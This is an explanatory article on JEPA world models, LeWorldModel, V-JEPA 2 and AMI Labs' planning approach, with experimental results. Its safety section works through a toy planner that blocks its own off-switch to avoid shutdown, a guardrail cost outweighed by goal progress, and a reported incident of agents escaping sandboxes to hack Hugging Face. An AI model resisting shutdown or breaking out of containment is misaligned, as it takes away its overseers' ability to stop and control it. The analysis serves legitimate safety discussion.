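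4. The program computes the two terms of the loss. The prediction term compares the predictor's output for the second, third and fourth frames with the encoder's output for the same frames, which makes 384 comparisons per batch. SIGReg then checks the 128 representations at each of the four time steps along 1,024 random directions.
5. The program adjusts all the weights in both networks to reduce the total.

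In symbols, with *o*ₜ for the frame at time *t* and *a*ₜ for the action:

*L* = ‖*P*(*E*(*o*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − *E*(*o*ₜ₊₁)‖² + *λ* × SIGReg

This is the general JEPA loss with the current frame as *x*, the next frame as *y* and the action as *z*. Maes and colleagues set *λ*, the only setting of the loss that needs tuning, to 0.1. PLDM has six such settings. The adjustments in step 5 also flow through *E*(*o*ₜ₊₁), so training can change the target, and only SIGReg prevents the model from collapsing.

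By Das and Chaudhari's reasoning, SIGReg should be fairly weak here. They compare the unevenness caused by a collapse with the sampling noise in a batch of *N*. The unevenness is 2(*d* − *r*) ÷ (*r*(*d* + 2)) for a representation that uses *r* of its *d* dimensions, and the noise is about 2 ÷ *N*. If LeWorldModel used only 96 of its 192 dimensions, the unevenness would be 0.010 and the noise in a batch of 128 would be 0.016, so the collapse would be hard to detect in one batch. But a weak push in a consistent direction adds up over the many thousands of batches in training.

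The encoder keeps much of the information in an image, even though it was never trained to reproduce one. Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to draw pictures from the encoder's 192 numbers, and the pictures showed the general scene. In a simulation of a robot arm moving a cube, pictures drawn from the model's predictions kept the cube's movement but lost the angle of the gripper. Losing the angle would matter for a task like grasping a handle, though it might not for pushing a cube.

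*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why no penalty of this kind can prevent such losses. SIGReg and VICReg measure whether a batch of representations is varied enough as a whole. If the images are varied, the representations can pass even when they contain nothing about how actions change the scene. In one simple task, the researchers tested whether actions with very different physical results also had very different predicted results in LeWorldModel. The rank correlation was only 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.53 after they changed the training, mainly by requiring a small extra network to work out the action from the change in the representation. This change trains the encoder to keep information about what the robot can affect, but it also adds a third term to the loss, which was attractive mainly because it had only two.

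### From the 2022 paper to V-JEPA 2

The joint-embedding part of JEPA is much older than the name. In 1993 LeCun and colleagues published a system that checked signatures by passing two of them through twin networks and comparing the outputs. In a 2022 paper, he added the predictor and the latent variable, and recommended preventing collapse with penalties such as VICReg's.

I-JEPA, developed mainly at Meta, followed in January 2023. It used the slow copy instead of the penalties LeCun had recommended. It hid four large blocks of each photograph, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, and gave the context encoder about a quarter of the image on average. Hiding scattered patches instead of large blocks cut accuracy in one test from 54.2% to 17.6%, presumably because a network can fill a small gap by continuing the texture around it.

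V-JEPA, which Meta released in early 2024, applied the same method to video by hiding regions of the picture across successive frames. V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, scaled this up and added a second stage, in which the researchers froze the trained video encoder and taught a new predictor how a robot's actions change the encoder's output. Freezing the encoder prevents it from collapsing, but also from learning to keep details the robot needs that it didn't learn to keep from the original videos. LeWorldModel avoids this limitation by training the encoder and predictor together, though on far less varied data.

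LeJEPA and LeWorldModel returned to the kind of remedy LeCun had proposed in 2022, after more than two years in which Meta's best-known JEPAs relied on the slow copy. None of these models has the layered stack of JEPAs he also proposed. The LeWorldModel paper lists it as future work, because its model can only plan a short way ahead.

### What AMI Labs has disclosed

AMI Labs describes a JEPA on its website but doesn't use the term. The company says that sensor data are "continuous, high-dimensional, and noisy" and that generative methods handle them badly, as in the noise example above. It also says its models will be action-conditioned. It does not appear to have published the architecture, loss, size or training data of the models it is building, or how it keeps them from collapsing.

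The published papers may not show how those models are built. LeWorldModel lists affiliations with Mila, New York University, Brown University and a Samsung laboratory, but not AMI Labs, although LeCun and Le Lidec both work at the company. Several people who built V-JEPA 2 also work there, so the company has experience with both the slow copy and the Gaussian regulariser.

AMI Labs also promises systems with "persistent memory", which the published JEPAs do little to provide. In its main tasks, LeWorldModel predicts from at most the last three frames.

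## How a world model is used to choose actions

A trained world model only predicts what an action will do. To choose an action, a robot also needs a goal and a way to search for actions whose predicted result matches it. LeCun treats this search as the main difference between AMI Labs' systems and LLM agents. In *World Models*, his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said LLM agents go straight from a situation to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions".

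Planning with a predictive model is much older than JEPA. In his slides, LeCun traces it to a method from 1962, and oil refineries and chemical plants have used a version called model predictive control for decades. Their models usually cover a modest number of measured quantities, such as temperatures and pressures. LeCun wants to plan with a model trained on video and other raw sensor data.

### The planning loop

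LeWorldModel, the small JEPA trained on recordings of simulated robots, shows how this works. The user supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cube in the right place. The system then goes through six steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into representations, *z_0* and *z_g*.
2. The planner proposes many candidate sequences of *H* actions. *H* is called the horizon.
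3. The predictor works through each sequence one action at a time, using each prediction as the input for the next.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between the last predicted representation, *z_H*, and *z_g*.
5. The planner uses the best sequences to propose better ones, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, takes a new picture and returns to step 1.

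With *P* for the predictor, the planner's task is to:

choose *a_1*, …, *a_H* to minimise ‖*z_H* − *z_g*‖², where *z_t* = *P*(*z_(t−1)*, *a_t*)

The networks' weights stay fixed throughout, and only the actions change. The actions don't have to be movements. In his *Daedalus* interview with Manyika, LeCun suggested using the same kind of search to design chemical compounds, treat patients and control industrial processes.

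### Searching for a plan

Take an agent that stands at 0 on a line and has to reach 3. At each step it can move by −1, 0 or +1, and the planner looks three steps ahead. The representation is simply the agent's position, and the predictor adds each action to it. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans:

| Final position | Number of plans | Squared distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
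| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 7 | 9 |
| −1 | 6 | 16 |
| −2 | 3 | 25 |
| −3 | 1 | 36 |

The best plan is (+1, +1, +1). A computer can easily check all 27 plans, but 25 steps with three choices each would give 847 billion, and a robot arm can move by any amount, not just one of three. Maes and colleagues therefore use the cross-entropy method, which draws plans at random, keeps the best few and makes similar plans more likely in the next draw.

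At first, each action on the line has a one-in-three chance at every step. Suppose the planner draws each of the 27 plans once and keeps the best four, which are the perfect plan, (+1, +1, +1), and the three that end at 2. At each step, three of those four plans have +1 and one has 0, so the planner sets the probabilities for the next round at 75% for +1, 25% for 0 and 0% for −1. The chance of drawing the perfect plan rises from 3.7% to 0.75³, or 42%. If the planner draws 64 plans in the second round, about 27 of them will be perfect, so the best ten will all be perfect and the search will end.

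For actions that can take any value, the method adjusts an average and a spread for each action instead of a set of odds. Either version can settle on a plan too early. In the line example, the planner will never try −1 again after one round, which would be a mistake if the best route started with a step back.

LeCun prefers differentiable world models because they let a planner calculate how a small change in each action affects the score. On the line, starting from (0, 0, 0), the slope is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6 for every action. Moving each action by one sixth of the slope in the opposite direction gives (+1, +1, +1) in one step. Real networks are far less regular, and following the slope can lead to a plan that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

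Both methods take a lot of computing. A planner that tested 300 plans in each of ten rounds and predicted five steps for each plan would run its predictor 15,000 times before the robot moved. A system that goes straight from image to action needs only one pass through its network.

### Small errors and long plans

Now suppose the line slopes slightly, so that the agent slips back by 0.1 at every step, and the predictor has not learned this. After (+1, +1, +1), the predictor outputs a position of 3, but the agent is at 2.7. After 30 steps forward, the agent is 3 units short of its predicted position.

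A learned model can do worse because each wrong prediction becomes the input for the next. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of LeWorldModel. The last column below assumes that the existing error also grows by 10% at each step.

| Steps planned | Each step adds 0.1 | The error also grows by 10% a step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 16.4 |

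In LeCun's slides, the planner applies the world model "auto-regressively in representation space", so its errors accumulate, which is one of his objections to LLMs. The usual remedy is for the system to act, observe what happened and correct itself, much as an LLM agent does when it runs its code and reads the error message.

If the agent on the line replans after every move, its first step takes it to 0.9, and the new picture shows it there. The next two steps take it to 1.8 and 2.7. It then waits, slipping back slowly, until another step forward would bring it closer to the goal. From then on, it stays within 0.6 of the goal. On the 30-unit journey, it reaches 29.7 after 33 steps, whereas the agent that followed its original plan stopped at 27.

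Replanning can't undo a mistake such as dropping a glass, and it requires a new search each time. Maes and colleagues compromise by carrying out the first few actions of each plan before replanning. Gao and Xu instead use a predictor that estimates the result of the first two, three or more actions directly from the current image, so an error in one prediction doesn't feed into the next. But this predictor has to learn the effects of whole sequences of actions, which are far more varied than single actions.

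### Planning at several levels

Short plans limit the errors but can leave an agent stuck. For example, an agent may be against a wall, with the goal 2 units away on the other side and the only door 10 units along the wall. If plans are scored by squared distance from the goal, standing still scores 4, while taking three steps towards the door scores 2² + 3² = 13. Every short plan that heads for the door scores worse than standing still, so the agent stays at the wall however often it replans. To find the route through the door, the planner would have to plan about 22 steps ahead, and the errors build up again over that many steps.

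LeCun proposes hierarchical planning as a remedy. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level uses broad predictions over hours to choose an airport and decide whether to take a taxi or a train. "Get to the airport" then becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. Each level sets goals for the more detailed level below it, down to the lowest level, which controls individual movements.

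Planning in stages can greatly reduce the number of plans to check. A plan of 30 steps with three possible actions at each step has about 206 trillion versions. If the plan is divided into three stages of ten steps, with three possible subgoals for each stage, the planner compares 27 combinations of subgoals and then checks 3 × 59,049 detailed plans, or about 177,000. The top level also makes only three predictions, so it has fewer chances to make an error.

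These savings depend on choosing good subgoals. If the top level chooses a noon flight and traffic makes it impossible to catch, even perfect planning at the lower level won't help. The top level needs a representation that leaves out the traffic lights but keeps whatever determines how long the taxi will take, and it has to learn this representation from data. LeWorldModel has only one level. LeCun lists hierarchical planning among the abilities AMI Labs' systems should have, and calls the complete architecture a "long-term vision".

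### When the score is wrong

On the line, moving closer to the goal always lowers the score. In a representation of 192 numbers, the distance to the goal also depends on everything else the encoder has kept. If a misplaced cube adds 4 to the squared distance and the arm's shadow on the table adds 20, the planner can reduce the distance more by moving the arm until its shadow matches the goal picture than by moving the cube.

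The opposite problem occurs when the encoder drops something important. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) froze LeWorldModel's encoder and trained simple models to read a simulated robot's state from its representations. These models could barely recover the gripper's rotation, with a correlation of at most 0.11 between the estimated and true angles. A planner using those representations would struggle to distinguish a correctly turned gripper from one turned sideways. When the researchers also trained the encoder to capture the robot's joint angles and position, the correlation rose as high as 0.98. But this training requires readings from the robot's own sensors as well as images.

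A world model can be accurate on average and still unreliable for planning, because the search makes prediction errors more dangerous. Given 1,000 candidate plans that would all fail, for example, the model might predict 999 of them correctly but wrongly predict that the last will succeed, because it involves a strange twist of the arm that was never in the training data. A random choice would land on that plan once in 1,000 times, but the planner will pick it every time because it has the best score.

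Gao and Xu offer a partial defence. Their system can predict the end of a plan directly, or predict a point in the middle and continue from there. If the two predictions differ, the planner can penalise that plan, but this doesn't catch plans for which both predictions are wrong in the same way. In his slides, LeCun recommends adjusting the world model when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, which works only where a failed attempt does little harm.

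### Guardrails and the claim of safety

AMI Labs says on its website that its models will let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails", and LeCun's slides call its systems "controllable and safe". He promised "steerable and safe" AI in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard in March 2024. He made a stronger claim in a 2025 interview with *Newsweek*, saying that people could give such systems goals and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

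LeCun argues that developers make LLMs safe mostly by fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour, which makes bad answers rarer, but nobody can test every possible prompt. A planner, by contrast, carries out only actions that its search has scored. If engineers add a penalty for dangerous states to the score, the penalty applies to every decision, including those in situations that never came up in training. In a talk that Language Log transcribed, LeCun described this as safety by design rather than by fine-tuning.

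His diagrams put a guardrail cost on every predicted state along the way, as well as a task cost on the last one:

total cost = ‖*z_H* − *z_g*‖² + *w* × (the sum of the guardrail costs of *z_1* to *z_H*)

Suppose a hot plate sits at position 2 on the line, and each visit to it has a guardrail cost of 1. The agent can cross it to reach 3, for a total cost of *w*, or stop at 1, for a cost of 4. With *w* set to 10, it stops, as it should. If the goal is then moved to 10, with the same three-step horizon, stopping at 1 costs 9² = 81, while crossing to 3 costs 7² + 10 = 59. The agent now crosses the hot plate, because the guardrail still adds only 10 to the cost, while getting closer to the goal saves 32.

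Engineers can fix this example by forbidding position 2 instead of penalising it. LeCun's slides use both "constraints" and "costs" for guardrails. A hard constraint would support his safety claim much more than a cost would, as long as the planner has a safe option left when no plan satisfies every constraint.

Even a hard constraint applies only to predicted states. Suppose the agent has to stay below 1.2, and the model doesn't account for a slope that pushes the agent forward by 0.1 a step. A three-step plan predicted to end at 1 will actually end at 1.3. Engineers usually leave a margin larger than the worst error they expect. They can estimate that error for a refinery with a well-tested model, but it is much harder to estimate for a neural network that may be used in situations unlike anything in its training data.

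A refinery's model also has an entry for pressure, so an engineer can directly set a limit such as "keep the pressure below 10 bar". None of the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's representation is labelled "distance to the nearest person", so another network would have to be trained to estimate that distance from them. The search could then find plans that appear safe only because the estimate is wrong. A guardrail also can't recover information that the encoder has dropped, as LeWorldModel's mostly did with the gripper's rotation.

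Goals are just as hard to specify. A picture of a clean kitchen doesn't show whether the robot broke a plate and hid the pieces. It may also show a window that happened to be open, and a robot trying to match the picture will open the window.

LeCun's "by construction" claim is true of the calculation, since the planner picks the plan with the lowest score it has found. But a low score doesn't guarantee that the prediction will come true or that the user wanted that result. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the design has the advantage that engineers can change a guardrail without retraining the model and reject a plan before the robot moves. AMI Labs doesn't appear to have published a test of its guardrails. LeWorldModel's published objective has no guardrail term and scores only the final state, so any damage done on the way wouldn't affect its planner's choice.

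### LeCun's view of AI risk

Some researchers fear that a capable planner would resist being switched off, whatever its goal. In an online debate that Parlons Futur reproduces, a commenter named Elliot Olds told LeCun that power and survival are useful for almost any ultimate goal.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will switch off the agent on the line before it moves, leaving it at 0 with a cost of 9. Going straight for the goal then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. If the agent spends its first step blocking the switch, it can only get to 2, but the cost there is 1. The planner therefore blocks the switch, although nobody gave the agent a goal of surviving. A guardrail cost of more than 0.8 for touching the switch would prevent this, which supports LeCun's approach in cases that engineers foresee, but not in those they miss.

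In the same debate, LeCun answered that people could build a second AI, with equal resources, whose only purpose was to disable the first. This assumes that the second AI is ready in time and that its builders control it better than the first.

He has dismissed fears of an existential threat from AI for years, and a 2024 TIME interview discussed his description of the threat as "preposterous." 박 reported that he called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul in October 2026. He argued that current systems aren't clever enough to control humanity and that no superhuman AI will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually in many fields. He also said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards.

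LeCun has compared AI with aircraft before, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. The comparison is a good argument for testing and regulation but a poor one for safety by construction. Careful engineers built the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, but two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 because of metal fatigue. Jets became safe after decades of crashes and investigations.

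LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about a recent series of incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He may be right about the sandboxes, but if agents that do exactly as asked can break into another company's systems, a machine that can only accomplish its given goals isn't necessarily safe.

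He also told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". AMI Labs has its own interest, since it presents its systems as the safer alternative.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are deeply concerned about the risks. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Bengio said his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". But in November he warned in a CBS News interview that "we're racing towards huge dangers". His non-profit laboratory, LawZero, is working on an AI that would predict the consequences of actions without having goals of its own, and could be used to check other systems' plans. LeCun also wants a machine that predicts consequences, but he would give it goals and rely on the guardrails.

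## What experiments with JEPA models have found

When LeCun founded AMI Labs, the best evidence for his approach was V-JEPA 2, a model his old laboratory at Meta had released in June 2025. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained its billion-weight video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million photographs. They added a predictor with about 300 million weights for a robot arm.

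The researchers trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering the arm by remote control, sometimes failing at the task. They used roughly one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video. Robot data is slow and expensive to collect, so a method that needs little of it would be valuable. Nearly all of the team worked at Meta's FAIR laboratory, and two had posts at research institutes in Montreal.

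### A robot arm in two laboratories

The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The arms were the same make as the one in the training recordings. Each arm had one ordinary camera and received its goals as pictures.

The researchers compared V-JEPA 2 with two other systems. Octo, an open model from 2024, maps images directly to actions, and they trained it further on the same robot recordings. Cosmos is Nvidia's video generator, which they adapted to predict the results of the arm's movements. The table gives success rates over ten trials of each task in each laboratory. A dash means they reported no result.

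| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 15% | 75% | 60% | – |
| Carry a box to a position | 70% | 75% | 70% | – |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

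Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 44% and 97%, so small differences between models mean little. The largest differences are still too big to be chance. V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed the cup in 16 of 20 attempts, while Octo did so in 3. Assran and colleagues write that V-JEPA 2 did better than Cosmos on every skill, but each model grasped the box in two of ten attempts.

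The difference in planning time is clearer. On the same graphics chip, V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action and Cosmos took four minutes, although V-JEPA 2 tested ten times as many candidates. That made it about 150 times faster per candidate. Picking up an object and placing it took up to 18 actions, which would require about five minutes of computing with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting every pixel wastes effort, at least for planning. However, the team believed that nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, and specialists might have got better results from it.

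The researchers also did some of the planning for the pick-and-place tasks by giving the arm three pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The system switched to the second picture after four actions and to the third after ten more. LeCun wants the upper levels of a hierarchical planner to choose those intermediate goals, but V-JEPA 2 has no upper levels.

The camera's position also mattered, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move when it receives a command, and that is often impossible when the robot's base is out of view. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments. In one reaching test, the best-scoring action pointed in the right direction but was only about half the correct length. The robot could make up for this by planning again after each movement.

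### What the video encoder learned

The team also tested the encoder without a robot, by training small classifiers on its output. It was best at recognising movement. In short clips of people handling objects, it identified the action 77.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the best rival encoder tested. On photographs of objects, which contain no movement, it scored 85.1%, while SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on captioned images, scored 88.0%.

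Another test used videos of people cooking. The system had to predict each action one second before it began, choosing from a list of 3,568. Its top five guesses included the correct action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system, which used a large language model. Accuracy fell when the system had to predict further ahead.

Scaling up a JEPA model and its training improved recognition only modestly. Training on eleven times as many videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, and tripling the size of the encoder added 1.5. With longer training and higher-resolution video too, the average rose from 84.2% to 88.2%, which removed about a quarter of the errors. These tests don't measure whether larger JEPAs also plan better, which matters for AMI Labs because it has raised a lot of money for computing.

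### LeWorldModel against its rivals

By the team's figures, training the largest version of V-JEPA 2 took the equivalent of about seven years on a single graphics chip, whereas training LeWorldModel takes only a few hours.

Maes and colleagues, who include LeCun, tested it on four simulated tasks:

- In Two-Room, a dot has to go through a door to reach a point in the next room.
- In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move into a given pose.
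- In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.
- In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube to a target.

The model learned each task separately from 10,000 recordings, or 20,000 for Push-T. For each trial, the researchers picked a moment from a recording and used the image from 25 steps later as the goal. The agent had 50 steps to reach it. Every goal could therefore be reached in 25 steps, and a single plan covered the whole distance, so success in these trials is weak evidence of how the model would do on longer tasks.

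LeWorldModel's two main competitors were PLDM and DINO-WM, neither of which is a generative model. LeCun had helped to develop both. PLDM is the earlier JEPA with seven terms in its loss. DINO-WM trains only a predictor and uses a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, which was trained on about 124 million images.

Two groups with no apparent connection to AMI Labs have since trained and tested LeWorldModel themselves. Qiao and colleagues are at two Chinese universities, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Predictive but Not Plannable*, are at Hokkaido University in Japan. The table gives success rates in per cent. Gao and Xu list the results in its first three columns.

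| Task | PLDM | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel | Rerun by Li and colleagues | Rerun by Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 97 | 100 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| Reacher | 78 | 79 | 86 | 81 | 86 |
| Push-T | 78 | 74 | 96 | 90 | 96 |
| Cube | 65 | 86 | 74 | 72 | 73 |

Both reruns came within six points of the original on every task, so the results are reproducible. LeWorldModel scored highest on Reacher and Push-T, but it scored below DINO-WM on Cube and below both DINO-WM and PLDM on Two-Room. The comparison with PLDM may be slightly unfair, because Maes and colleagues tuned PLDM's settings on Push-T and kept them for the other tasks, while PLDM's developers had tuned them for each task. However, LeWorldModel's largest lead over PLDM was on Push-T, the task PLDM's settings were tuned on.

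LeWorldModel's clearest advantage is speed. Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and finishes a plan in under a second. It turns each image into a single list of numbers, whereas DINO-WM keeps a separate list for each small patch of the image. In tests by Li and colleagues, LeWorldModel scored 1,024 candidate plans in 35 milliseconds, while a version of DINO-WM took 4.5 seconds to score half as many, making it about 260 times slower per plan.

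The single list also loses information, such as the gripper's rotation in Cube. A simple linear model could estimate that rotation from DINO-WM's representation with a correlation of 0.83. Maes and colleagues suggest that Cube's three-dimensional scenes make it harder to train an encoder from scratch. DINOv2 had already learned from far more varied images. With the same computing budget for planning, however, LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM on both Cube and Push-T.

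The researchers also tested whether the model could detect impossible events, by measuring how far its predictions were from what happened next. In all three simulations, the error jumped when an object suddenly moved to a random place. A sudden change of colour had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant. LeCun's claim that AMI Labs' prototypes detect when a ball turns into a cube is therefore plausible, though neither test involved a change of shape.

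### Why the simplest task was hard

Two-Room is the simplest of the four tasks, yet LeWorldModel did worse on it than both rivals. Maes and colleagues suspected that the cause was SIGReg, the penalty that spreads representations evenly in every direction. The dot's position needs only two numbers, but SIGReg pushes the encoder to vary all 192 numbers in its representation.

Later work makes SIGReg an unlikely main cause. Three groups kept the penalty, changed something else and got a better result. Gao and Xu, at Xi'an Jiaotong University, raised the success rate on Two-Room from 87% to 98% with Fast LeWorldModel, which predicts the result of several actions at once. Li and colleagues also reached 98%, and Qiao and colleagues reached 93%. Maes and colleagues themselves found that a linear model could recover the dot's position from the representation almost perfectly, with a correlation of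 0.996. The planner sometimes failed to get the dot through the door even though the representation contained the dot's position.

Li and colleagues blame the planner's measure of distance, which ignores walls. They added a small network, trained on the recordings, that estimates whether the agent can get from one state to another within a given number of steps. If state B comes 12 steps after state A in a recording, they label B as reachable from A within 15 steps but not within 10. The "not within 10" label can be wrong, because the recorded agent may have taken a detour when a five-step route existed.

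They also trained the predictor on several steps in a row, with each prediction feeding into the next, as happens during planning. The changes made the most difference on a further task called Wall, where an obstacle blocks the direct route:

| Version of LeWorldModel | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
| Extra training only | 52.8% |
| Reachability training | 60.0% |
| Training on several steps in a row | 69.6% |
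| Both kinds of training | 74.8% |
| Full method | 83.6% |

In the full method, the planner can also use the reachability estimate to choose between plans, which probably accounts for the last 8.8 points. Extra training alone raised the score by only 2.4 points, from 50.4%. On Push-T, which has no wall, the full method made no real difference. DINO-WM's published score on Wall is 96%, so the small model is still well behind after the correction.

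The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction isn't enough for good planning. It also shows researchers can reduce the problem without abandoning JEPA, since the encoder and predictor kept their original design.

Fast LeWorldModel averaged 90.5% over the four original tasks, compared with 85.8% for LeWorldModel and 84.8% for DINO-WM. It also cut planning time in Gao and Xu's test from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds. Maes and colleagues needed less than a second for one plan, so these times presumably cover a large batch. Adding a check that two ways of predicting the same outcome agree raised the average to 92.0%, but planning then took 25.7 seconds. On Cube, this version still scored lower than DINO-WM, at 82% compared with 86%.

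### Noise, colour and missing information

Dust, changing light and electronic noise can degrade a factory camera's images. Qiao and colleagues tested LeWorldModel with altered camera images, leaving the goal picture and the simulated physics unchanged. Random noise cut its success rate from 96% to 15.3% on Push-T and from 88.4% to 65.7% on Two-Room. Making the colours more saturated cut it to 14.0% on Push-T and 54.8% on Two-Room.

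These results challenge the main argument for JEPA, which is that it learns to ignore irrelevant detail. This is probably because the encoder was trained on clean simulated images, so it never learned to ignore noise. A JEPA learns to drop the unpredictable details in its training data, but it won't necessarily ignore new ones.

In another test, the researchers compared LeWorldModel's predictions for 12 action sequences from the same starting point, with and without milder noise. On Push-T, the noise changed which sequence had the largest predicted effect in 55% of cases. A planner that relies on such predictions will often choose the wrong action even though nothing in the scene has moved.

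Their AVL-JEPA requires the representations to preserve information about actions and trains the model to make the same prediction from a clean image and a slightly noisy one. Success under strong noise rose to 81.5% on Push-T and 88.7% on Two-Room, but AVL-JEPA had an advantage in this test because it had trained on noisy images and LeWorldModel hadn't. Success with saturated images also rose, to 62.0% on Push-T and 86.7% on Two-Room, even though AVL-JEPA had not trained on changed colours. On clean images it matched LeWorldModel on Push-T, did better on Two-Room and Cube, and was about one point worse on Reacher.

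Yan and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus and a company called COCO Matrix, found that training the encoder to capture the robot's joint angles and position also made predictions more accurate. After 150 simulated steps on Cube, their model's prediction error was 67% lower than LeWorldModel's.

To see whether the new representations were more useful, the researchers trained a small network to choose each action directly from the current and goal representations, without any search. After five passes through the training data, the network succeeded on 95.0% of Cube trials with the new encoder and 80.7% with LeWorldModel's. With LeWorldModel's encoder, it reached 89.7% after 100 passes.

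By comparison, LeWorldModel solves only 72% to 74% of Cube trials with the usual search over candidate plans. The comparison is rough because the tests used different goals and success criteria, but it suggests that a JEPA's representations may be more useful to a trained controller than to the kind of planner LeCun recommends.

Researchers close to LeCun have also reported weaknesses. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes two papers from late May, one with a formal proof about JEPA and the other with a benchmark on which current world models proved brittle. The proof appears to be the one about LeJEPA by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero. It covers only certain simple worlds, so Tech Times gives it too much weight in calling the pair the "first rigorous public signal" of whether the science behind AMI Labs' valuation is on track. The benchmark result is easier to accept,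 since people close to LeCun had little to gain from reporting it.

### A driving test with AMI Labs' name on it

In *AD-E2E-JEPA* (September 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether JEPA world models could plan a car's path. All four researchers are at New York University, and two of them, LeCun and Wancong Zhang, also list AMI Labs as an affiliation.

The researchers tested the system on recordings from NAVSIM, a public collection of real driving scenes, without driving a car. For each scene, the system received two seconds of images from the front camera and, as its goal, the real image from four seconds later. It then predicted the result of each of 256 possible paths and chose the one whose predicted representation was closest to the goal's. Because a real car would not have that future image, the test measures how well the model predicts the effects of steering and speed, but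 not whether it can decide where to go.

On average, the goal was about 20 metres away. The main results on all 12,146 test scenes were:

| Model | Paths compared | Average distance from the goal | Driving score, out of 100 | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 256 | 14.6 m | 39.8 | 0.7 s |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 256 | 4.0 m | 67.3 | 0.8 s |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 8,192 | 2.8 m | 72.9 | 18.2 s |

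The driving score combines safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, with progress and comfort. LeWorldModel did badly, missing the goal by nearly three-quarters of the distance to it. It trained on 10 hours of driving, compared with 70 for the version of AD-E2E-JEPA in the table. But AD-E2E-JEPA still did much better than LeWorldModel when it trained on the same 10 hours, scoring up to 64.9.

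DINO-WM and a related model called JEPA-WM were far more accurate than LeWorldModel on a sample of 100 scenes, ending about four metres from the goal. But they needed more than 90 seconds to plan four seconds of driving. Zhu and colleagues then trained a small network to compress the detailed output of a frozen image encoder, leaving one-sixteenth as many patches and a quarter as many numbers for each. This made planning about 100 times faster than with DINO-WM or JEPA-WM and kept most of their accuracy.

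Even so, the best result took 18.2 seconds, which is much too slow for a moving car. Most of its 2.8-metre error was in how far the car had travelled, but the average sideways error of 0.8 metres is enough to matter in a lane about 3.5 metres wide.

This system, which has AMI Labs' name on it, predicts representations, as LeCun recommends, but they come from DINOv3, an encoder that Meta trained on still images rather than video. Zhu and colleagues chose DINOv3 because an earlier study, which LeCun co-wrote, had found that it worked better in JEPA world models than V-JEPA 2's encoder did.

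The researchers also used their compressing network in a more conventional system that imitates human drivers. The system's driving score was 85.4, compared with 80.2 when it used an untrained network of the same kind. The best system they list, WA-JEPA, scored 91.7. It combines JEPA training with imitation, and it used cameras pointing in several directions and much more computing power. JEPA training seems useful for driving, but the best results so far also depend on imitating human drivers.

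### Comparing a small text model with large LLMs

A study that Balestriero and LeCun posted on 29 October 2026 compares the representations formed by a JEPA with those formed by LLMs. Cadot reported their claim that a small model well supplied with training data represents the world better than a much larger LLM. The JEPA, which learned from text, has 109 million weights, while the largest LLM in the comparison has 72 billion. The JEPA's representations matched those of vision models more closely than the LLMs' did.

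To measure this kind of match, or alignment, researchers usually take a set of photographs with captions. They feed the captions to the text model and the photographs to the vision model, and check whether both treat the same items as similar. Suppose there are three items, a cup, a mug and a lorry:

| Pair | Similarity in the text model | Similarity in the vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and mug | 0.9 | 0.8 |
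| Cup and lorry | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mug and lorry | 0.1 | 0.2 |

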